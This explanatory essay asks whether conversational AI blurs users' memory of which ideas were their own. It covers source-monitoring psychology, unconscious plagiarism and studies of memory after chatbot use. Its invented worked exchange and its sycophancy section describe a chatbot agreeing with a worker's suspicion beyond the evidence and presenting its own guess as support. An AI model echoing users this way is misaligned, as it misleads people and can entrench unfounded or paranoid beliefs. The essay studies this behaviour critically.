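# Can conversational AI impair users' ability to tell their own ideas from outside confirmation?

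## The question and the terms it needs

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Widely used chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are networks that have learned from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People use chatbots to look things up and write code, but also to think aloud, and much of what they type is half-formed, such as a plan, a worry about a symptom, or a suspicion about a colleague. The reply often restates the idea in better prose and adds a reason or two for it.

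If chatbots make people lose track of which ideas were theirs, psychologists would call that a failure of source monitoring, the processes by which a person judges where a memory, idea or belief came from. Everyone makes such mistakes sometimes. Marcia K. Johnson and Karen J. Mitchell, in their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, give the example of telling a joke to the person you heard it from. But a chatbot user could also remember exactly who wrote what and still count their own idea as confirmed by someone else when the chatbot repeats it.

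### A worked exchange

Suppose a worker tells a chatbot that their manager has cancelled two one-to-one meetings in a row, and that they think the manager plans to dismiss them. The chatbot replies that this sounds worrying, that two cancellations in a row do look like a pattern, and that managers often avoid private meetings with people they are about to dismiss. The worker adds that the manager has also asked for a written summary of their current projects. The chatbot answers that this fits, since the summary may be for whoever takes over the work. When the worker asks whether they are imagining things, the chatbot says no, the concern is reasonable given the cancelled meetings and the preparations for a handover. That evening the worker tells a friend the whole story and says that even the chatbot sees the pattern.

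The exchange is invented, which makes it easy to trace each claim to its origin.

| Claim | Who introduced it | Did information enter from outside the worker's account? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager cancelled two meetings | Worker | No |
| The manager plans to dismiss the worker | Worker | No |
| The cancellations form a pattern | Chatbot | No: a new word for the worker's two facts |
| Managers often avoid people they are about to let go | Chatbot | Perhaps, about managers in general; nothing about this one |
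| The manager asked for a project summary | Worker | No |
| The summary is for a handover | Chatbot | No: a guess about the worker's report |
| The concern is reasonable | Chatbot, when the worker asked | No |

The worker supplied everything specific to this manager. The handover began as the chatbot's guess, but by the last reply it is listed among the grounds for concern as if the worker had observed it too.

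The generalisation about managers is the hardest entry to classify. It may well be true, and a language model can supply knowledge that a user lacks. But the chatbot gave no source for it and offered it because the worker had mentioned dismissal. If the worker had asked whether the manager was overworked, the chatbot could as easily have replied that one-to-one meetings are the first thing busy managers drop.

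An echo is a reply that restates or extends the user's claim without adding information from elsewhere. The second and third replies are echoes, and the first comes close. If the chatbot had searched the company's website and reported an announcement of job cuts, that reply would not have been an echo.

### Three different errors

A month later, the worker might say, "I only asked about some cancelled meetings, and it told me I was going to be dismissed." This would be an externalising error, in which the worker takes their own idea to have come from someone or something else. In an internalising error, the worker takes an idea that came from outside to be their own, as in "I worked out that the summary was for a handover."

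Psychologists study both errors under the name of reality monitoring, the part of source monitoring that separates what a person thought or imagined from what they saw or heard. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, tested it in 45 young adults with familiar word pairs. Participants either saw or heard a whole pair, such as "Laurel and Hardy", or got only "Laurel and" and had to supply the rest. When later asked which had happened, they made externalising errors at a higher rate than internalising ones, so healthy people make externalising errors too. Remembering a word pair is very different from remembering who first voiced a suspicion, and Garrison and colleagues only suggest that the same processes might apply to the origin of knowledge, attitudes and beliefs.

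Suppose the worker has a perfect memory and can label every line of the transcript correctly, knowing that they brought up dismissal and the AI brought up the handover. They still feel surer than before, because they count the AI's reply as a second opinion that agrees with theirs. This is dependence neglect, which means knowing who said what but treating a reply shaped by one's own words as independent evidence.

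That is partly a matter of degree. If a chatbot sometimes disagrees with people, its agreement has some value, and a reply may contain a good argument that the user had missed. The error is counting the reply as a second witness when only the worker witnessed the manager's conduct.

We can't tell from the remark to the friend which error the worker has made, if any. "Even the assistant sees the pattern" is accurate in the narrow sense that the word "pattern" came from the chatbot, and the worker could say it whether or not they remembered who first raised dismissal. Showing them the transcript would help. If they are surprised to find that they raised dismissal themselves, their memory had misled them. If they answer "of course I did, but it agreed with me", the error is in how much weight they give the chatbot's agreement.

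Evidence for one of these errors is therefore not evidence for the others. An experiment that asks people which ideas were theirs tests their memory, but does not show how much weight they give to a chatbot's agreement. Measuring people's confidence before and after an agreeable reply does not show whether they misremembered anything. It may not even show whether they made a mistake, because a good new reason in the reply should change their confidence.

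Even the two memory errors can vary independently. *Two Faces of a Coin?*, a systematic review of source monitoring in autism, describes a study in which participants took part in a first-aid simulation and then recalled it freely. Autistic participants credited more of their own actions to the experimenter than the comparison group did, but made no more internalising errors. The difference in externalising disappeared when interviewers asked guiding questions. In another study in the review, autistic participants were more likely to claim that they had performed an action nobody had performed.

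### Why the reply follows the user's words

A language model generates each reply from the text in front of it. That text can include the user's latest message, the conversation so far, standing instructions from the developer and, in some products, a stored memory of the user (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026, *Technological folie à deux*). The worker's suspicion was therefore part of the text for the first reply. By the third reply, the text also included two earlier replies that had gone along with the suspicion.

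Dohnány and colleagues simulated something close to the worker's case. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, played a user who wondered whether their team had intentionally left them out of lunch. A second copy played the chatbot. Over 300 ten-turn conversations, more paranoia in the user's message predicted more paranoia in the chatbot's next reply (a regression coefficient of 0.45), and the chatbot's paranoia also predicted the user's (0.37). No human took part, and the researchers assigned the chatbot one of six characters, some of which were meant to reinforce paranoia. The result is better evidence about how such models adapt to a conversation than about what happens to people.

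A model's reply depends on the user's words but need not agree with them. A model could respond to the worker's suspicion with three innocent explanations. The usual explanation for a tilt towards agreement is training on human ratings. People compare pairs of replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which reply they would prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that score well. If raters prefer agreement, this training pushes the chatbot towards sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its replies less accurate.

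Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a preference in 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset. They scored each pair on 23 features and checked which features predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Raters also favored truthfulness, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

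How a modest preference can grow in training is the subject of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In their idealised model, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by a factor that rises with its reward:

new probability of reply *y* ∝ old probability of *y* × e^(β × reward of *y*)

β is the strength of the training. When β is small, training makes the model agree with users' mistakes more often if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. The size of the change also depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the model would have agreed before training. If the model would almost never have agreed, *p* is near zero and the increase is small.

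To measure how often reward models favor agreement with a mistaken user, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. On the remaining questions, correcting replies scored higher, and choosing the best-scoring replies made agreement rarer.

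These questions had known answers, but no model knows what the worker's manager intends. The untrained model's chance of agreeing is therefore probably well above zero, where the formula allows a bias in the rewards to have the most effect.

Newer evidence suggests that the preference for agreeable replies is weaker than the usual account implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared preferred and rejected replies in three datasets of human judgements. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which uses raters from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets.

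Much of the preference was also for appropriate agreement, such as agreement with true claims. But for contested claims about morals and personal relations, the category closest to the worker's, the gap was 19.6 points in Chatbot Arena, 14.7 in the Anthropic data and 3.3 in Community Alignment. Training on human ratings therefore does reward agreement, but how much depends on whose ratings the developer collects and what they are about.

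Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a source of agreement unrelated to ratings. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models.

They count agreement as sycophantic only where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. By that definition, the chatbot could have called the worker's concern understandable without being sycophantic. Treating two cancelled meetings and a request for a summary as preparations for a handover counts as sycophantic, because the evidence does not support that conclusion.

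### Belief evaluation, delusion and "AI psychosis"

Source monitoring identifies where an idea came from, and belief evaluation is the separate process of testing a candidate belief against other knowledge and evidence before accepting or keeping it. The worker could do this by finding out whether the manager had cancelled everybody's meetings that week, or by asking what the summary was for. Dependence neglect is a failure of belief evaluation, because the worker knows where the agreement came from but does not use that knowledge when deciding what to believe.

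A delusion is a fixed belief that persists despite conflicting evidence. The worker does not have one, because the suspicion may be correct and nothing has contradicted it so far. If the manager explained the cancellations, renewed the worker's contract and put them in charge of a new project, and the worker took each of these as another attempt to hide the plot, a clinician would start to suspect a delusion.

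The core symptoms of psychosis are delusions, hallucinations and disorganised speech, according to the American diagnostic manual as summarised in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025). None of the three errors in the worked exchange is one of these symptoms.

Newspapers use "AI psychosis" for reported cases of delusions that took shape or deepened during long conversations with chatbots. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes such cases as rare overall. The term is not a diagnosis, and Hudon and Stip use it only as a descriptive label. In Harvard's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous complains that people now apply it to any case involving AI, whether the chatbot triggered the illness, worsened an existing one, helped develop a delusional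 story, or was only the subject of the delusion.

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident interviewed in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026), dislikes the term because it implies that the chatbot caused the illness, and prefers "AI-associated psychosis". Sarma has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause, and heavy chatbot use may sometimes be a similar sign.

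## How people judge where a thought came from

A month after the exchange, the worker still remembers the idea that the project summary was for a handover, but needs more than the idea itself to say whose it was. The main account of how people make this judgement is the source monitoring framework, which grew out of a 1981 paper on reality monitoring by Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set it out more fully in 1993. According to the framework, memories carry no label for their origin. People judge the origin by comparing a memory's features with what they expect real and imagined experiences to be like, as the Cambridge researcher Jon Simons explains in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Sorting Out What is Real* (2017).

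### The cues people use

According to Schooler (1986), in *Qualities of the unreal*, Johnson and Raye proposed that memories of things a person saw or heard should hold more sensory detail and more information about place and time. Memories of things a person imagined should hold more traces of the mental work that produced them. The feelings that come back with a memory are another cue to its source.

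The worker will probably credit the chatbot if they can picture the word "handover" in its reply, and themselves if they remember lying awake and connecting the summary with the cancelled meetings. Sensory detail is less useful than usual in a text chat because the user's own messages appear on the same screen as the chatbot's.

People misjudge where a memory came from when its features are typical of a different source. According to *Neural Processes Underlying Memory Attribution on a Reality monitoring Task*, people are more likely to mistake imagination for perception when they imagine something vividly, or when the image comes to them automatically and so leaves few traces of effort.

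People usually judge where a thought came from quickly, by the general quality of the memory. They can also check by reasoning about the content. The worker might reason that they know nothing about how managers behave before a dismissal, so that generalisation must have come from the chatbot. But this takes effort, and Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, note that people may not do it when the task is demanding.

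When a memory has few distinctive features, people judge its source by how familiar it feels and how easily it comes to mind. Neither is reliable. For example, a thought can come easily because the person had it first or because they read it twice yesterday in clear prose. In *The AI Memory Gap*, a study of memory after chatbot use, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) note that people tend to take fluency as a sign that they produced something themselves, and that language models write very fluently.

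In a typical reality-monitoring experiment, participants see some items, imagine others, and later say which they saw. Henkel and Franklin ran three such experiments in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*. Participants more often claimed to have seen an imagined object if it looked like something they had seen or was related to it in meaning. The more such objects they had seen, the more errors they made. For example, someone who had imagined a lollipop might remember seeing one because they had seen a magnifying glass. A chatbot's restatement of a user's thought resembles that thought far more closely than a magnifying glass resembles a lollipop.

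Repeatedly recalling something can make people worse at judging where it came from. In *Erroneous memories arising from repeated attempts to remember*, participants saw some pictures and imagined others, then tried several times to recall them before being tested on which were which. With repeated attempts, they recalled more items but also said they had seen more of the ones they had only imagined. These errors were especially pronounced when the earlier attempts had not required them to think about source. The worker who tells the story to one friend after another, without saying who suggested what, is in much the same position.

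Taking part in a conversation gives people some protection against confusing who said what. In *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, Raye and Johnson (1980) had two students take turns producing single words while others listened. The speakers were later better than the listeners at identifying who had produced each word. In the word-pair experiment by Garrison and colleagues, people judged source more accurately when they had said the words aloud than when they had only thought them. Typing a message probably leaves a stronger memory than only thinking it, though neither experiment tested that.

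### Claiming ideas and giving them away

In 1989, Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the experiment that most later work on borrowed ideas builds on. Groups of four students took turns naming examples of a category. Each student then tried to recall only their own examples, and finally to think of ones nobody had given. The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes the results from a book by the psychologist Ronald Kellogg. When recalling their own examples, 75% of participants included at least one that belonged to someone else, and when asked for new ones, 70% repeated at least one that had already been given. Psychologists call this cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. Recalling someone else's example as one's own is an internalising error.

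The error rate per answer was much lower, at 3 to 9% according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018). The two sets of figures are compatible, because a person who gives 16 answers with a 9% chance of error on each has a 78% chance of making at least one. Some of the errors may have been guesses, because Brown and Murphy required participants to give a fixed number of answers.

People make the same mistake with a machine. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and later plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had. The task was also different, so the computer may not have caused the increase.

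People also find it harder to tell where an idea came from when the possible sources are alike. In *Monitoring Source in an Unconscious Plagiarism Paradigm*, Landau and Marsh (1997) had participants solve a puzzle with a partner and then recall their own solutions. Participants claimed more of the partner's solutions when the two people's contributions were made harder to tell apart, and fewer when they were made easier to tell apart. Neither change affected how often participants repeated old solutions when trying to find new ones. Finding new solutions is less demanding because a person can reject an old one simply for feeling familiar, whereas recalling their own solutions requires knowing where the familiar ones came from.

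These experiments asked people to recall only their own ideas, so they could detect people claiming someone else's idea but not people crediting their own idea to someone else. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, therefore asked some participants to recall their partner's ideas instead. Pairs of people named eight members each of categories such as fruit and furniture, and came back after a day and after a week. People trying to list their partner's answers made about twice as many source errors as people trying to list their own.

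This probably doesn't show a bias towards giving ideas away, because people remember their own answers better, so more of their own come to mind whichever list they are writing. In a follow-up, 19 participants sorted everything they could recall into two columns, one for their own ideas and one for their partner's. After a day, they put 6.3% of their own recalled ideas in the partner's column and 9.4% of the partner's in their own. After a week, the figures were 17.2% and 22.1%. The difference between the two kinds of error was not statistically significant, but the increase over the week was.

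How someone asks about a conversation may therefore affect which errors they hear. If a friend asks the worker "what did the chatbot say?", the worker is likely to include some of their own suspicions when listing the chatbot's ideas.

When people falsely remember an item that nobody produced, they tend to attribute it to someone else. Psychologists call this the "it-had-to-be-you" effect. People may reason that they would remember having the idea if it had been their own.

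### Why improving an idea does more than hearing it again

In *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005) added a stage to Brown and Murphy's procedure. After the group had produced its ideas, participants imagined and rated a quarter of them, thought of improvements to another quarter, heard another quarter a second time, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, they claimed more of other people's ideas as their own if they had improved them. Imagining the ideas did not have this effect, although it helped participants recall their own ideas as much as improving them did. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, where participants could earn money by avoiding plagiarism.

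Perfect and Stark later repeated the procedure with two sets of topics. In one experiment, 27 students working in groups of four invented unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. In the other, 29 students suggested ways to improve things such as their university course and the city centre. A week later, students in both experiments listed the ideas they thought were their own. The table shows what share of those ideas had come from someone else.

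| What the participant had done with the ideas | Unusual uses | Student life and the city |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.6% | 26.8% |
| Imagined them | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| Improved them for their own use | 36.6% | 41.5% |
| Improved them for an older person's use | 36.2% | 41.1% |

The percentages understate the effect, because improving ideas also helped people recall more ideas that really were theirs. In the first experiment, participants claimed as their own an average of 0.26 ideas from other people that they had done nothing with and 1.37 that they had improved for their own use, about five times as many. In the second experiment, the averages were 0.62 and 1.59, about two and a half times as many.

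Perfect and Stark explain this by what people remember of their own thinking. Thinking up an improvement is much like thinking up an idea. A week later, the person remembers inventing something to do with the brick and takes this as a sign that the idea was theirs. Imagining the brick leaves a visual memory, which is easier to tell apart from a memory of inventing something.

The Plymouth group tested several other explanations, including familiarity. *The Effects of Idea Elaboration on Unconscious Plagiarism* (Stark, 2005), a thesis with 11 experiments, found that imagining ideas a second time did not lead people to claim more of them as their own, while improving them a second time led people to claim many more. If familiarity were responsible, both should have had the same effect. Perfect and Stark put the increase after two rounds of improving at up to 13 times the usual number.

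To test whether people claim improved ideas as their own because the ideas are better, the researchers gave participants arbitrary ratings of the ideas and said they came from judges. Participants were more likely to claim ideas they had improved more often, but the ratings did not affect which ideas they recalled as their own. Personal relevance does not explain the result either, since the table shows that improving an idea for an older person had almost the same effect as improving it for oneself.

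*Elaboration inflation* (Stark and Perfect, 2006) reports the test most relevant to chatbots. Some participants imagined and rated ideas that another participant had already improved. They had all the extra detail but had not invented it, and they did not later claim those ideas as their own at a higher rate. Reading someone else's elaboration is therefore not enough to produce the effect.

Elaborating on ideas may even reverse the usual direction of error. Hollins and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which people who had not improved the ideas credited more of their own to their partner than they claimed of their partner's. When they had improved the ideas, they did the opposite. The study also presented the partner as an expert on one of the topics, so elaboration may not be the only cause of the reversal.

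### Reality monitoring in psychosis

A person who hears a voice when nobody is speaking may be mistaking their own inner speech for an outside voice, an externalising error made during the experience itself. Psychologists have therefore given reality-monitoring tests to people who hallucinate. *Modality-general and modality-specific processes in hallucinations* describes considerable evidence of biased reality monitoring in patients who hear voices, but mixed evidence in the general population. *Testing continuum models of psychosis* found no reduction in source monitoring ability among healthy people prone to auditory hallucinations.

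The bias may also be only part of the explanation for patients. A person might disown inner speech because it is so at odds with how they see themselves, even if their reality monitoring is otherwise sound.

Brain research offers a possible reason why patients and healthy voice-hearers differ. Simons points to the anterior prefrontal cortex, just behind the forehead, as important for reality monitoring. *Paracingulate Sulcus Morphology and Hallucinations in Clinical and Nonclinical Groups* proposes that hallucinations begin with unusually strong activity in the brain's sensory areas. In patients, the prefrontal areas that should recognise this activity as self-generated are underactive. In healthy people who hallucinate, the sensory activity may be so intense or vivid that even normal monitoring fails to recognise it as self-generated.

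*A Review of Multimodal Hallucinations* cites a study of people with schizophrenia in which a shorter paracingulate sulcus, a fold in the medial prefrontal cortex, was associated with a 19.9% higher likelihood of hallucinations, whichever sense they affected. The figure does not measure how often patients misjudge where something came from.

The evidence for a causal role would be stronger if improving people's reality monitoring reduced their hallucinations. Simons mentions a 2012 study in which intensive cognitive training improved reality monitoring in 15 people with schizophrenia. As of 2017, it was unclear whether such training would make hallucinations less frequent.

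Disturbed reality monitoring is a weaker explanation for delusions than for hallucinations. Simons says that it helps to account for both, but the accompanying example, an imagined voice that someone takes to be real, is a hallucination. Some delusions are about where a thought came from, such as thought insertion, in which a person believes that someone else has put thoughts into their mind. But a person can hold most delusions while knowing where the idea came from. If the worker became deluded about the manager, they might correctly say that they had worked out the plot by themselves. An error about origin would not explain why they kept believing it, so theories of delusion also deal with how people evaluate beliefs.

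Most chatbot users resemble the healthy voice-hearers more than the patients. When a chatbot restates a user's idea, the user sees it on the screen in words they did not write. Their memory of the idea then includes sensory detail from outside, and even someone whose monitoring system works normally could take that detail as evidence that the idea also came from outside.

### What the framework predicts for a partner who rewords one's thoughts

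In most of these experiments, no partner put a person's own idea into better prose. The study by Zindulka and colleagues is an exception, because participants wrote sentences about some of their own ideas with a chatbot's help. The framework's predictions about such a partner depend on who did the mental work.

Suppose the chatbot suggests the handover and the worker spends the evening working out who might take over each project and when. Going by the elaboration studies, the worker should come to remember the handover as their own idea. They should be much less likely to do so if they only read the chatbot's explanation. A chatbot that does all the elaborating may therefore cause fewer internalising errors than one that asks "what else might fit?" and lets the user answer.

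For ideas that began with the user, the main risk is an externalising error. The chatbot's reply closely matches the worker's suspicion about dismissal, and Henkel and Franklin's results suggest that sensory detail from the memory of one could become attached to the memory of the other. The risk should be greater for thoughts that the worker had but never typed. If the worker had privately wondered about a handover before the chatbot mentioned it, the only message to remember would be the chatbot's.

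How much each party writes may also affect who gets credit for an idea. In group experiments that Hollins and colleagues review, people who had produced a larger share of the ideas credited fewer of their own to others and claimed more of other people's as their own. When people can't remember who said something, they seem to guess that it was whoever said the most. A chatbot often replies to a single sentence with several paragraphs, so users who guess this way will credit it with too many of the ideas.

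Fluency has the opposite effect, because people tend to take ideas that come easily as their own. The framework doesn't predict which cue will have the stronger effect, so it could explain either result after the fact. A useful experiment would have to vary one cue while holding the other constant.

If chatbots write with recognisable phrases, headings and tone, users should find it easier to tell the chatbot's contributions from their own. Landau and Marsh's results suggest that users would then claim fewer of those contributions as their own. The benefit should shrink as people forget the exact wording and remember only the gist. It should also shrink if the chatbot picks up the user's vocabulary, or if the user pastes its sentences into their own notes.

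But style identifies who wrote a sentence, which is not always who had the idea. If the worker remembers the handover in the chatbot's voice, they will correctly credit the chatbot. If they also remember their own suspicion about dismissal in that voice, because the chatbot worded it better, they will wrongly credit the chatbot with the suspicion.

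## What people remember as their own after working with a chatbot

In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people sometimes thought of an idea themselves and then had a chatbot help them write it up. A week later, they wrongly said they had come up with more than a third of these ideas with AI support. No other laboratory study so closely resembles the situation of a worker who types a suspicion into a chatbot and gets it back in better prose.

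### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 200 people online, of whom 184 completed both parts properly. In the first part, each participant worked on eight practical problems, such as how to help employees spot scam emails or how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, they gave five solutions of one to three keywords each. For half of the problems, they could use a chatbot in a sidebar, running on GPT-4.1-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2025), and paste from it. For the other half, the software locked the chatbot and disabled pasting.

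Participants then expanded each of their 40 ideas into a sentence, again with the chatbot for half and alone for the rest. Someone who had typed "workshops" might end up with a sentence about interactive training sessions that teach staff the common signs of a scam email.

The test came about six days later, and only 18 people guessed beforehand that it would be about remembering their earlier work. Participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never worked on. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said first whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and then whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI support. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

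| Who produced the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Confidence about the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| Participant with chatbot | Participant alone | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Participant alone | Participant with chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| Participant with chatbot | Participant with chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

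When participants had produced ideas with the chatbot and then written them up alone, they identified the source of those ideas less accurately than chance (50%), because they claimed most of them as entirely their own. The elaboration studies give reason to expect this, since putting an idea into a sentence takes some of the same mental work as inventing it.

### When the idea is the user's and the wording is the chatbot's

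When participants had an idea and wrote the sentence alone, they wrongly credited the chatbot with helping on the idea 7.6% of the time. That rose to 36.0% when the chatbot helped with the sentence but the idea was still their own. Accuracy fell by 28 percentage points, which Zindulka and colleagues report as an 86% drop in the odds of a correct answer, from about 12 to 1 to a little under 2 to 1.

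Participants skipped the source questions for sentences they didn't recognise, and one of the later analyses counts those sentences as wrong. If the table did the same, some of the 36% would not be externalising errors. But the table's percentages seem to leave them out. In the condition where the chatbot helped at both stages, participants were right about the sentence's source 89.2% of the time but recognised only 87.9% of the sentences, which would be hard to explain if every unrecognised sentence counted as an error. Even if they did count, they could account for only about 5 of the 36 points, because participants recognised 94.7% of the sentences in the own-idea, chatbot-sentence condition.

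Most of the 36% are therefore real externalising errors, in which people recognised their own idea and said that they'd had help with it.

In the two mixed conditions, participants said "with AI support" for 37.7% of the ideas they had produced with the chatbot's help and written up alone, and for 36.0% of the ideas they had produced alone and written up with its help. Their answers in these conditions therefore gave almost no information about where an idea had come from.

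Participants also could not tell when they were wrong about their own ideas in the chatbot's wording. Their confidence averaged about 80 out of 100 and was less than two points higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was practically zero for these ideas, compared with about 0.23 both when participants had done everything alone and when they had used the chatbot throughout.

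At the end, participants estimated what percentage of their answers had been right. On average, their estimates were 12% higher than their actual scores for ideas and 6% higher for sentences. These gaps are limited evidence of overconfidence because the actual scores counted every unrecognised sentence as an error and included the 20 unfamiliar ones, while participants may have been thinking only of the source questions they had answered. The scoring does not affect the finding that, in the mixed conditions, people were no more confident about an idea's source when they were right than when they were wrong.

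In the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka says that people who make this error may underestimate their own abilities. The harm would be different for somebody with a suspicion about their manager, who would remember having had help in forming it when they had formed it alone.

### Separating memory from guessing

A person can answer a source question correctly by remembering the source or by guessing. To separate the two, Zindulka and colleagues used a multinomial processing tree model. It treats each answer as the result of a short sequence of steps and estimates the probability of each step from the pattern of answers.

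For ideas, the model has three steps. The participant recognises the sentence with probability 0.86. If they recognise it, they remember the source of the idea with probability 0.39. If they don't remember, they guess "with AI support" with probability 0.43 and "on my own" with probability 0.57. The model can separate memory from guessing because the two affect errors differently. Better memory reduces errors on both the participant's own ideas and the chatbot's, while guessing "AI" more often increases errors on the participant's own ideas and reduces them on the chatbot's.

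For ideas whose sentence the participant recognised, the chance of each error is the chance of forgetting the source times the chance of guessing wrongly:

own idea called AI-supported = (1 − 0.39) × 0.43 ≈ 0.26

AI-supported idea called one's own = (1 − 0.39) × 0.57 ≈ 0.35

Out of 100 of their own ideas, participants would remember the source of 39 and guess about the other 61. They would guess correctly on 35 of those and wrongly credit the chatbot with helping on the other 26.

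On these averages, people claimed the chatbot's ideas more often than they credited it with theirs, the reverse of what Garrison and colleagues found with word pairs. With sentences, crediting the chatbot was the more common error. Participants remembered who had written a recognised sentence with probability 0.62 and otherwise guessed "AI" with probability 0.60. They therefore had about a 23% chance of crediting the chatbot with helping on their own sentence and a 15% chance of claiming a sentence it had helped with. The researchers suggest that people assume a bare idea was theirs because it feels like a thought, while a fluent sentence feels like something a chatbot would write. If so, participants took fluency as a sign of the chatbot's work, although people often take it as a sign of their own.

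The model uses one set of probabilities for all four conditions, so its 26% falls between the table's very different figures of 7.6% for sentences the participant wrote alone and 36.0% for sentences the chatbot helped write. Applying the same equations to each kind of sentence separately shows differences lost in the average. The calculation assumes that people remember the source equally well for both kinds of idea.

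| Who wrote the sentence | Remembers the idea's source | Guesses "AI" when they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 37.7% − 7.6% ≈ 30% | 7.6 ÷ 70 ≈ 11% |
| Participant with chatbot | 79.3% − 36.0% ≈ 43% | 36.0 ÷ 57 ≈ 63% |

On this rough calculation, people remembered the source of an idea no worse when the chatbot had helped with the sentence, but they were far more likely to answer "AI" when they did not remember. The extra externalising errors would then come from judging the idea by its wording.

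In such a model, a "guess" is any answer that does not come from accurate memory. It could be based on the style of a sentence, or on a vivid but false memory of getting the idea from the chatbot. People who were wrong about their own ideas still gave confidence ratings near 80, so they probably didn't feel that they were guessing.

### Weak points in the design

During the test, participants saw the sentence but not the keywords they had typed. If they judged the idea by the style of the sentence, their own ideas would look like the chatbot's whenever the chatbot had written the sentence. Many probably did this, since 58% mentioned tone, grammar, length or the choice between British and American English when asked about their strategies.

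Zindulka and colleagues reply that participants identified the source of sentences with 80 to 90% accuracy, whereas people trying to spot AI-generated text usually manage 50 to 55%. They conclude that participants must have relied mostly on memory. But people in detection studies judge strangers' writing, while these participants were looking for their own. The reply also covers only sentences, and participants did much worse on ideas. A test that showed only the word "workshops" would reveal how many of the externalising errors depend on seeing the chatbot's prose.

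The cause of these errors matters for the worker, who tells the story to friends without looking at the transcript. The errors should be rarer in ordinary conversation if they come only from reading a sentence and judging its style, but they could also occur there if people remember their own idea in the chatbot's wording.

The chatbot's sentence may also have changed the idea. Someone who typed "workshops" and got back a sentence about interactive sessions that let staff practise safe habits could reasonably say that the idea had some AI support. Conversely, participants may have thought of some of the "with chatbot" ideas without help while the chatbot was open. The researchers renamed this condition from "AI" to "withAI" because people and the chatbot had created those ideas together. Some of the 62% that participants claimed as their own may therefore have been largely theirs. The source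 of ideas from the condition without AI is clearer, because the chatbot was locked.

The experiment had no group that worked with another person, so it can't show that chatbots cause more confusion than human partners do. After a week, people in a study by Hollins and colleagues credited a human partner with about half as large a share of their own ideas as in this experiment. But they listed the ideas they could recall instead of judging sentences on a screen, and their partner had not rewritten their ideas.

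The researchers also deliberately chose problems that would not provoke emotional responses, and each participant produced 40 ideas in a single session of about 75 minutes. A person with one worry about their job has less to mix up and more reason to remember how it began, but they may also discuss it with the chatbot every evening for weeks. Six participants said that sources were easier to identify for topics they already knew, which weakly suggests that people keep better track of ideas that matter to them.

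The test covered where ideas came from but not whether they were good, so it can't show how the externalising errors affected people's beliefs.

### Facts people only read

Much of what a chatbot contributes is information the user reads but never works on, like the generalisation about managers who avoid people they are about to dismiss. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people remember that such information came from an AI. They told 101 German speakers to imagine researching for a pub quiz. Participants read 84 trivia statements in simplified screenshots of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written. After another task, they took an unannounced test containing the 84 statements and 42 new ones. For each statement they thought they had seen, they chose which website it had come from.

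People's errors show whether they remember the type of source. Suppose someone read on ChatGPT's site that volleyball was invented in Massachusetts. If they forget the site but remember that it was an AI, they might wrongly choose Gemini, Google's chatbot, but not Wikipedia. People who remember the type of source should confuse sources of the same type more often than sources of different types.

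Participants recognised statements well, with an estimated detection probability of 0.79. When they had forgotten which website a statement came from, the probability that they still remembered the source type was 0.00 for AI and 0.12 for human-written sites. The researchers assigned statements to websites at random, so the wording gave no clue of the kind Zindulka's participants relied on.

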